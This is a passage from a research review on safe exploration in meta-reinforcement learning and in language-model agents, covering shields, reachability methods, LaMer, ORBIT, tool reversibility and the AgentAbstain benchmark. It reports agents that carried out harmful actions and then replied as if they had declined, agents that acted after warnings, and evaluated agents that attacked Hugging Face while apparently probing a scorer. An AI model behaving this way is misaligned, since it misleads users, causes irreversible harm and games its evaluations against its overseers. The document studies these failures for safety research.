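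The shield relies on four cost critics. These are networks trained alongside the policy to predict the total cost from the current step to the end of the episode if the agent takes a given action. For each candidate action, the shield takes the highest of the four predictions, *Q*⁺, and subtracts it from the remaining budget *B* to get a margin:

$$b(a) = B - Q^{+}(a)$$

If the margin is zero or more, the action keeps its full weight. If it is negative, the shield multiplies the weight by *e*^b. With a remaining budget of 2, an action with a predicted cost of 3 keeps 37% of its weight, and one with a predicted cost of 5 keeps 5%. The shield checks all the actions in the dark room, and for the robots it checks eight sampled from SCARED's policy.

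The working version is more lenient than this formula. It multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 in the dark room and running tasks, and by 1.5 for Point and Car, before comparing it with the predicted cost. The shield also makes dangerous actions less likely rather than forbidding them.

Kwon and colleagues compared the shielded agent with plain SCARED on 100 test tasks in each of five environments. The averages over a whole lifetime in three of those environments were as follows.

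| Environment | Reward per episode, SCARED | Reward per episode, with shield | Cost per episode, SCARED | Cost per episode, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In the dark room, the shield raised the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal from 62% to 90% and roughly halved the number of obstacles the robot hit. The shield could increase reward because SCARED had not been using its budget well. With a budget near 1, SCARED earned fewer than 10 points in 50 episodes, so it reached the goal in fewer than a fifth of them, while the shielded agent earned more than 40 points.

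In Point and Car, by contrast, the shielded agent at first incurred more cost than plain SCARED. Its cost was lower only from the third episode in Point and the second in Car. From then on it averaged 2.99 compared with 4.0 in Point, and 2.37 compared with 2.95 in Car. It also collected more reward early on. This is a good trade-off if the environment can be reset, but without resets the high-cost early episodes would matter most.

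The stated objective permits this exchange. SCARED's formula limits the expected cost of each episode, but here Kwon and colleagues limit only the average over all episodes. With a budget of 2 and ten episodes, an agent could incur a cost of 11 in the first episode and 1 in each of the others and still stay within the limit.

Their theorem describes how the margin can change from one step to the next:

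$$b_{t+1} \ge b_t(a_t) - \Delta_t - L\varepsilon$$

The left side is the margin of the best candidate action at the next step. Δₜ is the amount by which the critics underestimated the cost in that step. ε is the largest error in predicting the agent's next internal state, and *L* is how sharply the critics' estimates change with that state. If the critics are accurate, an agent with a comfortable margin still has an action within the cost limit one step later. But errors of 0.1 per step could add up to 3 units of cost above the limit in a 30-step episode. Kwon and colleagues write that their analysis "does not certify closed-loop safety", meaning the safety of the agent and its environment over a whole run.

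A cautious critic's prediction should be at least as high as the cost of the next step plus the predicted cost of everything after it. In a slightly simplified check, this held for about 90% of steps in Point, Car and Ant, but for only 72% in the dark room and 71% in HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah also had by far the largest errors in predicting the agent's next state, which may be why the shield reduced reward so much there. About a fifth of the time in HalfCheetah, none of the sampled actions passed the shield's check, even when budget remained.

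A stricter shield, which removes every action that fails the check if any others pass, does not solve this. Its results were much the same in most environments, but in HalfCheetah it raised both reward and cost, perhaps because small errors can move an action across a hard threshold.

The shielded agent also became less safe in lifetimes longer than those it trained on. In Point, its memory covered about 20 episodes. Between the 20th episode and the 100th, its average cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5 and its reward fell by almost half. In Car, the agent had nearly stopped reaching its goal by the 50th episode. A robot in service may run far longer than any training lifetime, so good early behaviour is not enough to show that it will stay safe.

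An agent can also check the safety of imagined futures before it acts. In *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, a trained transformer generates several possible futures and keeps those that satisfy a Lyapunov condition, a mathematical test of whether a system stays within a stable region. The agent then adds these futures to its context as if they were experience, and acts on them without any change to its weights. The method reduced cost and failures on simulated robots while maintaining or improving reward. It lets an agent practice without doing damage, but only against dangers that its model can represent.

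### What a budget does not prevent

The agents in the dark room learn where an obstacle is by stepping on it. If the 25 obstacles were spread evenly over the 80 squares around the start, an agent would hit an average of 0.31 obstacles per new square, so a budget of two obstacles per episode would let it try about six new squares. The agent can remember the map and extend it in the next episode, but a budget of zero would stop it from exploring. A budget of this kind limits the damage an agent may do in each episode while it learns, but doesn't give it a way to learn without damage.

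The budget also refills at every reset. With a budget of 2 and 50 episodes, the agent is allowed to cause up to 100 units of harm over its lifetime. This makes sense if a reset repairs the harm. If the agent were breaking cups in a real kitchen, the user would care about the total and want one budget for the whole lifetime. SCARED's method could probably be adapted to that, but these experiments did not include that case.

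A more serious problem is that a limit on average cost can permit rare, severe accidents. Suppose an accident has a cost of 1,000 and a 1 in 500 chance of happening in each episode. The expected cost is 2 per episode, so an agent with a budget of 2 stays within its limit. Over 50 episodes, its chance of having the accident is about 9.5%. Designers can assign the accident a higher cost, but the critics then have to estimate a huge cost from a very rare event. This problem doesn't arise in the dark room, where a 30-step episode can't have a cost above 30.

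Averaging over tasks can also hide harm. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proved some of the first guarantees for safe meta-learning, but its bounds only limit the average violation across tasks. An agent could satisfy such a bound and still do great damage in one task if it did little in the others.

Ni and Kamgarpour's method first trains in a simulator, where violations do no harm. There it finds near-optimal policies for a representative set of tasks, plus a single policy that meets the safety constraint in all of them. On a new task, the agent begins with the safe policy and gradually mixes in better ones. They define exploration as safe if every policy the agent uses along the way meets the constraint, and they prove that their method achieves this with high probability. The method also performed well in a gridworld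 with unknown test tasks.

This agent doesn't have to hit hazards to find them, as long as some policy is safe in every environment. Often there is one, such as standing still. Kosoy's pair of environments has no such policy, because each action is fatal in one of them. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) concludes that a physical robot has to pause exploration if no available trial allows it to continue safely.

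The guarantee still concerns an expected value. Ni and Kamgarpour define a mixture as a random choice of one policy at the start of a run. Suppose the constraint requires an average safety score of at least 0, and the safe policy scores 0.2 while a more rewarding one scores −0.6. A mixture that picks the second policy in a quarter of runs averages exactly 0, so it meets the constraint even though those runs use an unsafe policy.

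### Estimating the chance of staying safe for good

In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) reject average costs for this reason. They define a region of unsafe states and train the agent to stay out of it at every step. Before each action, the agent estimates the probability that it will never enter that region.

This probability depends on what the agent knows. Picture a robot in front of two doors, one of which leads to a pit. If the robot thinks the pit is equally likely to be behind either door, then its chance of staying safe is 50% whichever door it opens. If it knows where the pit is, the chance is 100%, although the robot is standing in the same place. Li and colleagues therefore calculate safety for an *information state*, which combines the agent's physical state with its belief about the task. The safest achievable probability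 satisfies

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = g(s)\sum_{o} P(o \mid s,a)\; \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s_o, a')$$

Here *s* is the information state, and *g*(*s*) is 1 if the agent is safe now and 0 if it isn't. The sum runs over everything the agent might observe after action *a*, and *s*ₒ is the information state after observation *o*, with the belief updated. Once *g* is 0, the whole product is 0 and no later success can raise it. An agent that exceeds a cost budget in one episode, however, starts the next with a full budget.

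The equation also accounts for what an agent can learn from harmless probes. Suppose the robot can light a torch that shows where the pit is. It can then choose the right door, so lighting the torch has a safety value of 1, while opening a door at once has a value of 0.5. An agent that must keep this value high will light the torch before it opens a door. Pressing the unmarked button from the earlier example, which has a one-in-five chance of being good, would have a safety value of 0.2 if breaking the machine counted as unsafe, so the agent would not press it, however many episodes remained.

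The practical algorithm, ISDAC, uses one policy for reward and another only for safety. When the first policy proposes an action, a critic estimates its safety value. If the value is below 1 − δ, where δ is a small constant, the safety policy chooses the action instead. An encoder network summarises the agent's experience, so the agent adapts to a new task without changing its weights.

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on two versions of HalfCheetah. In one, the robot had to run forwards or backwards without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so about half the targets were above the limit. There were 100 training targets and 30 test targets. ISDAC kept violations near zero in both versions and earned competitive reward. When the target was too fast, it kept to the limit even though this reduced its reward. PEARL, a standard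 meta-RL method without a safety mechanism, often broke the limit. Adding a penalty on expected cost to PEARL reduced the violations but did not bring them close to zero.

These tests don't cover the most interesting part of the theory. The speed limit was the same in every task within each version, so the agent had to learn what earned reward but never what was dangerous. Exceeding the limit also did no lasting harm, because the robot could slow down and carry on. Li and colleagues did not compare ISDAC with SCARED or SafeMeta. They left out SafeMeta and two similar methods because they could not get those methods to perform well with the amount of experience allowed.

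The practical algorithm departs from the equation in three ways that would matter near a trap.

- The critic receives one random draw from the encoder's distribution over tasks, where VariBAD gives its policy the distribution itself. In front of the two doors, the draw might correspond to a pit on the left, and the critic could then rate the right-hand door as safe. It may be unable to tell a guess from knowledge.
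- To make training stable, Li and colleagues discount the future. The discounted value is the chance of staying safe until a random stopping time. If the discount is 0.99 per step, a disaster that is certain to happen in 500 steps still leaves a safety value of 0.993.
- The threshold applies to one action at a time. The agent may take any number of actions that each carry a risk of up to δ, and these risks compound as in Shaik and Venkataraman's formula.

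A discount close to 1 and a δ that shrinks over time would narrow the last two gaps. Narrowing the first would require a critic that receives the whole belief.

Information-space reachability comes closest of these methods to handling traps. It treats entering the unsafe region as final, accounts for the agent's uncertainty, and favours safe ways of gathering information. This judgement is based on its definition of safety, because neither test contained a trap. Unlike ISDAC, SCARED and the shield have faced hidden hazards in unfamiliar layouts, but those hazards were minor and the safety budget reset after every episode. A convincing test would combine hidden dangers with permanent consequences and give the agent at least one harmless way to detect the dangers.

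### Someone has to define the harm

All of these methods need someone to specify what counts as harm. SCARED and the shield need a cost after every action, in training and after deployment, because the agent learns about a new environment from the costs in its memory. ISDAC needs a function that marks states as safe or unsafe. A simulator can supply these signals easily. In a real kitchen, somebody has to build a sensor that detects a cracked glass or a scorched cable, and the agent will treat any damage the sensor misses as harmless.

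Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a budget may take expert knowledge, and that SCARED does not remove the risk from hazards nobody has modelled. They recommend human oversight and additional safeguards. The hand-written safeguards that Amodei and colleagues discussed require designers to list possible failures. When an agent is trained with costs, designers need to list only the kinds of harm, since the agent can work out for itself where the obstacles are, but it can't add a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure.

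## Do language-model agents learn to explore this way, and do they probe unsafely?

The agents described so far moved through toy rooms or controlled simulated robots. Many agents that now do everyday work run on large language models, networks that learn to continue text. Such an agent reads its instructions and a record of what it has done, then writes its next action, and a program carries out that action, which may be editing a file, sending a message or moving money. Like RL² and AdA, the agent can learn from the record while its weights stay fixed, but it often works in environments that do not reset.

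### Language models began as poor explorers

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could explore without special training. They described a bandit in words, usually as a set of buttons, and asked the model which one to press. In the main version, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%.

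The simplest prompt listed every earlier press with its result and asked only for the next choice. GPT-4 played this version 20 times, for 500 rounds each. In more than 60% of runs, it pressed the best button a few times and then never again, much like the greedy rule. In some other set-ups, the model failed in the opposite way, by pressing all the buttons about equally often to the end.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried 32 prompt designs, and only one combination of prompt and model led to good exploration. They gave GPT-4 a hint to explore and the average payout of each button so far, and asked it to reason step by step. GPT-4 then earned about as much as Thompson sampling, but it failed without the averages. People may not know how to write such a summary for a complicated task, so the researchers concluded that models might need training to explore.

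Later models still have some of this problem. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegates work to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds, and one peer is better. Over 30 runs, the agents tended to choose a peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, often the worse one.

Agents seem to do better when the environment offers obvious ways to gather information. The five models in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) could scan and measure their surroundings as well as move and handle objects. They generally scanned and measured early, though some did much more of this than others.

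An agent that explores too little, settling on the first plausible action, is not necessarily careful, because it runs few experiments but also skips the harmless checks that would have revealed a danger.

### How LaMer passes credit between attempts

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied RL²'s multi-episode objective to a language model. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three episodes on the same task. Every episode starts from the same state, and the lifetime ends early if the agent succeeds. For an action at step *t* of episode *n*, the outer loop counts this much reward:

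$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here *g*ₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the episode, *g*₀⁽ᵐ⁾ is the reward from a whole later episode *m*, and *N* is the number of episodes. The discount γ_traj sets the weight given to later episodes. If it were 0, training would not reward the agent for learning anything for the next attempt.

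LaMer's discount between episodes is usually 0.6, and the reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure. If we ignore the smaller discount within episodes, an action in a failed first episode earns 6 points of credit when the agent succeeds on its second attempt, and 3.6 when it succeeds on its third. Unlike AdA's discount per step, LaMer's discount between episodes doesn't depend on how long the episodes last.

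The agent adapts by reading its own notes. After a failed episode, the agent is shown its actions and prompted to identify mistakes and write a better plan, which is added to the context for the next episode. The outer loop credits each note with the reward from the following episode, so it also trains the agent's note-writing.

Agents with only the notes outperformed agents with both the notes and a full record of earlier attempts. In Minesweeper, for example, they solved 80.5% of boards within three attempts, compared with 74.4%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the notes work better because they are short and focused.

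Unlike RL²'s memory, these notes also let developers read part of the agent's exploration strategy. In one published Minesweeper reflection, the agent recommends opening cells in "areas where the numbers indicate a higher likelihood of a mine" to locate the mines. This could be a sensible probe, since the agent gets the same board again after each failure. But other parts of the plan contradict each other, so it could also be muddled reasoning by a small model.

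### What repeated attempts taught the agent

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on several tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and pushing a box into a corner can create a dead end. In Minesweeper, it opens the safe cells of a 6 by 6 board with three hidden mines, and opening a mine ends the game. In Webshop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description. They compared this agent with one trained by GiGPO, the strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning method they tried. The GiGPO agent learned from the same number of episodes, each played separately.

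| Task | Training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within two | Solved within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single episodes | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | Single episodes | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | Single episodes | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

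The comparison agent had no memory of its earlier attempts in these tests. When the researchers gave it that memory, it solved 60.4% of Minesweeper boards within three attempts, so memory accounts for only part of LaMer's advantage.

LaMer also did better than the single-episode agent on unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. Training covered chores such as cleaning and heating objects. On two new chores, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and 50.2% at fetching and placing two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the single-episode agent. The exploration strategy therefore carried over to new chores, although the setting was the same kind of house and the agent was still free to fail.

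LaMer did worse than the single-episode agent on its first attempts at Minesweeper and Webshop. Training could favour this because the objective also counts rewards from later attempts. With the usual discount between episodes, LaMer scores about 6.0 points per lifetime on Minesweeper, and the single-episode agent about 5.4. If only the first attempt counted, LaMer would score 4.4 points and the single-episode agent 5.2, so the single-episode agent is the better choice for a user who can make only one attempt.

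The lower first score doesn't appear in every model, so it may not be a deliberate sacrifice. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the Minesweeper experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer, which is trained over several episodes, solved 47.7% of boards on its first attempt, compared with 39.1% for the single-episode agent.

The reward is a clearer reason for concern, because an agent earns 0 whether it hits a mine or leaves the board unfinished. The score therefore gives it no reason to prefer a harmless failure to a destructive one. LaMer has no equivalent of SCARED's separate cost signal, which would distinguish the two.

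### The 2026 successors

The closest follow-up is ORBIT, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained a model on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack, with three episodes per lifetime. The reward was the number of successful episodes. They then tested the model on two games it had never played, maze navigation and Mastermind (deducing a hidden sequence). The model kept its whole record and was not prompted to reflect.

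As a control, Lin and colleagues trained the same model on the same five games, but rewarded it for each episode separately. By the third episode, ORBIT solved 55% of the mazes, compared with 45% for the control and 22% for the original model. In Mastermind, ORBIT succeeded 59% of the time and the control 21%, which was less than the original model's 27%.

They also counted the new states each agent visited after it had failed.

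| Agent | New states in episode 2, after one failure | New states in episode 3, after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Single-episode training | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 4.69 | 1.48 |

Single-episode training produced about four-fifths of the increase in episode 2. Training over several episodes made the agent somewhat more inclined to try new places, but it probably helped more by teaching the agent to use what it found.

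Other projects have extended the idea. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents over several episodes of games against other agents, and reports that they cope well with opponents they have not met. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies a similar scheme to search agents, which start each attempt with reflections on earlier ones. *RubricEM* (2026) trains a research agent to turn judged experience into reusable guidance, and notes that most earlier work of this kind used synthetic tasks or tasks with easily checked answers.

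*Look Before You Leap* (2026) instead rewards exploration directly. In its experiments, agents trained only on task success gained little or nothing from a separate exploration stage, and some did worse with one. Agents trained with an explicit exploration reward made much better use of the stage. As with DREAM, however, something must offset the reward for gathering information if the most informative action is also destructive.

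Lin and colleagues describe a possible use of ORBIT in which an agent learns to operate a company's software. The agent starts by "probing unknown tools" in the first episode, corrects its errors in the second, and works reliably in the third. In ORBIT's system prompt, they tell the model that each episode resets the environment, but a company's software is not guaranteed to reset. If the agent sends a customer the wrong email in the first episode, the customer will still have that email when the second begins.

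### How much of the world can an agent put back?

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) separate the agent's context from the state of the outside world. An operator can always delete part of the context, but can restore the world only as far as the agent's actions allow. They sort those actions into four classes.

| Class | What the operator can do afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
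| Idempotent | Nothing needs undoing | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Undo the effect exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable | Make the result acceptable, at some cost | Sending an email, booking a ticket |
| Irreversible | Nothing adequate | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

LaMer and ORBIT agents learned under the opposite arrangement, in which each reset restored the environment but left the agent's memory intact. Zhai and colleagues point out that better planning cannot undo the consequences of an email the agent has already sent. Developers can instead add ways to undo actions or schedule irreversible steps last.

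The proportion of real tools that cause lasting changes is hard to measure. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) graded 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software. Their scale runs from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, the least reversible class, which includes anything that intentionally discloses information to outsiders. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4, so more than half of the 203 tools above R0 were in R4.

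Waghmare and Sufi prepared these draft grades with the help of AI. One of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving grades that an AI proposed. The reviewed grades matched the drafts for only 75 of 148 tools. For 67 of the other 73, the reviewer graded the tool as less reversible than in the draft, so the disagreement gives little reason to think the drafts exaggerate the problem.

Waghmare and Sufi also say that exact restoration would require three conditions. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or whoever it acts for must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The reset in a dark room meets all three automatically. A backup of a public message meets the first but not the third, because people will remember reading the message.

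Even a successful undo can do damage if other people are using the same system. In one test, an agent edits a file and a colleague then adds something to it. Restoring the original file removes the colleague's work along with the agent's edit. Deleting a table that the agent created can also destroy a row that somebody has since added, although the database then looks as it did before the agent acted. Training environments seldom include a colleague whose work a reset could destroy.

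About 62% of the tools in the registry only read information, so an agent often has a harmless way to probe. AdA had no such option in "Wrong pair disappears", where the only way to learn which objects to combine was to combine them. An agent that makes an irreversible change when it could have looked something up has made an avoidable mistake.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents recognise when they should not act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail. In one version the agent should do the job, while in the other the detail makes the job wrong, harmful or unjustified, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. For instance, the request may lack a necessary fact, two records may conflict, or a required tool may fail.

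An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. For tasks that change something, a program checks the record of tool calls for the critical action, and a language model judges whether the final reply amounts to a refusal or a question.

None of the 17 models passed 60% of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The models did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action, but in only 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Only Opus 4.7 did better on restraint than on action.

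The models were not clearly more cautious when an action would change the environment. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed it and in 61.8% of those that only involved getting information. A well-designed agent would be more careful with tasks that change the environment, since a wrong payment is harder to correct than a wrong report.

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, it carried out the critical action or delivered the inappropriate answer, then replied as if it had declined. Liu and colleagues call this *post-hoc abstention*. A user who reads only the final message would think nothing had happened. The behavior was much more common in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1% and 8.6% of the relevant runs that involved changes.

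A related failure was to act before resolving a problem with the task. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 transferred $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying the transfer was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

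Few of these actions look like probes, since the agents don't seem to have taken them mainly to learn something. Often they already had the information. In the tasks where the warning appeared only during the work, the agent had received it from a tool and carried on in 74% of the failed runs. AgentAbstain is therefore stronger evidence that agents fail to stop when they should than that they probe unsafely.

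The flight example shows how training in resettable environments could teach a bad order of actions. Suppose a hasty agent cancels a booking and then looks for another seat, while a careful agent looks first. Both finish the task if a seat is available and fail if none is, but when they fail, the hasty agent has left the traveller without a flight. A reward that counts only finished tasks scores the two agents equally, and if the simulator restores the booking after each episode, losing it has no later consequences.

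A check outside the agent can catch some of these mistakes. Waghmare and Sufi's software grades each proposed call and by default asks for approval at R2 and above. A version of it would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run on 1,209 recordings of harmless work.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tests a guard that pauses an agent when the agent lacks a necessary fact, can't verify something or has no clear authority for the next step. Across 144 scenarios, the runtime checks blocked about nine in ten hazardous actions, but authorised work remained usable in only 75% to 92% of cases. Guards like these do not depend on why an agent behaves badly, but developers who want to change its training need to know the cause.

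### Why might an agent take such risks?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The research non-profit METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) likewise describes the attack as part of the agents' research into the scoring.

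On that reading, the attack was a probe. But that purpose doesn't explain what produced the behaviour, and the outside evidence is limited. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI restricted METR's investigation to one week of a two-month episode.

**Training over repeated attempts** is the explanation most relevant to inheritance. An agent that could always try again in training may act as if it can do so in an irreversible system. LaMer shows that such training can produce agents that do worse at first and better later, and its reward does not account for damage. But in Lin and colleagues' experiment, most of the increase in new states came from single-episode training. The failures in AgentAbstain also don't require this explanation, because an agent that ignores a warning it has already read is not gathering information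 for a later attempt.

Training can **reward success by any means** even when the agent gets only one attempt per task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the incentive to proceed without justification *compliance bias*. Most benchmarks score task completion, so an agent that guesses a missing detail may succeed, while one that asks may run out of steps. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite an observation that some graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. If training uses similar scores, the agent has little reason to stop.

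An experiment in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. The researchers compared a model before and after ordinary reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, sampling 16 actions from each version in identical situations. The trained version chose better actions in only 46.8% of the situations in a coding task and 42.8% of those in FrozenLake, a small grid game.

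The result reversed when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice. The trained version then did better in 67.3% of the coding situations and 65.7% of those in FrozenLake. It had improved mainly at recovering from errors, and the average quality of its individual steps fell during training on the coding task. An agent that makes ordinary choices and repairs the bad ones can score well in a simulator, but Zhu and colleagues warn that this approach is risky with financial or database operations, where mistakes may be impossible to repair.

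Still, rewarding success need not remove an agent's caution. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents kept 84% of the gains from safety training after later training for helpfulness alone. How much caution an agent loses probably depends on its earlier training and on whether later tasks reward unsafe shortcuts.

**Imitation of human text** could also contribute. People often write about fixing software by trying one change after another, usually on systems they can restore. A model that learned from such accounts might repeat the method on systems it can't restore, much as a model trained by algorithm distillation imitates the exploration in its training data.

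Some evidence suggests that variety comes from this stage. Jiang and colleagues' original model tried more varied sequences of actions than either trained version. LaMer preserved more of that variety than single-episode training did, so part of its exploration may be inherited from text. But the original model rarely succeeded, and the models Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested explored badly. Imitation alone probably doesn't produce long, purposeful experiments, although it may supply the individual steps.

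**Misread instructions** explain some accidents more simply. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a failure, documented by Microsoft, in which an agent told to "get rid of" one record deletes the whole database table. Such an agent isn't exploring or knowingly taking a risk. Contradictory instructions were among the hardest cases in AgentAbstain, which fits this explanation. Misreading is a weaker explanation when the agent repeats a warning accurately and then ignores it. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a document's confidentiality label before producing the protected content.

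These causes can work together. A model might learn a risky method from human text, use it because the instructions are vague, and repeat it because training rewards the result. For the failures in AgentAbstain, reward for finishing tasks seems a better explanation than repeated attempts, because many of the agents had already identified the problem. For the attack on Hugging Face, the public evidence doesn't show which of the four causes were responsible.

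### The comparison that would isolate repeated attempts

To separate the effect of repeated attempts from that of a reward that ignores harm, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks for the same total number of episodes. Half the copies would learn over lifetimes of several episodes, with memory and credit carried across resets, and the other half would learn from single episodes. Within each half, some copies would lose reward for causing damage and others would not.

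All the copies would then use unfamiliar tools in a sandbox, with one attempt each. In every task, they could learn the same fact through a harmless step, such as looking up a record, or through an irreversible action. Any damage would last until the run ended. If the copies trained over several episodes chose the irreversible action more often than the single-episode copies with the same reward, the repeated attempts during training would be the likely cause.

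Two more checks would cover the remaining explanations. Testing the original model would show whether the habit came from text. Explicitly telling the model in half the runs that nothing resets would show how much the habit depends on the instructions. The second check is especially relevant to ORBIT because its training prompt mentioned the resets.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Two teams come close in how they trained their models. Jiang and colleagues compared several-episode and single-episode training with equal numbers of episodes, and Lin and colleagues used the same model and games for both kinds. But both teams measured success and variety in environments that reset, and neither counted irreversible probes. AgentAbstain measures unwanted actions, but it compares finished models from different companies, whose training differs in many ways besides the number of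 attempts.

A result from small models would not by itself explain what OpenAI's agents did. METR has asked AI companies to let independent researchers run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, one aim would be to find out whether reinforcement learning produced the misbehaviour.
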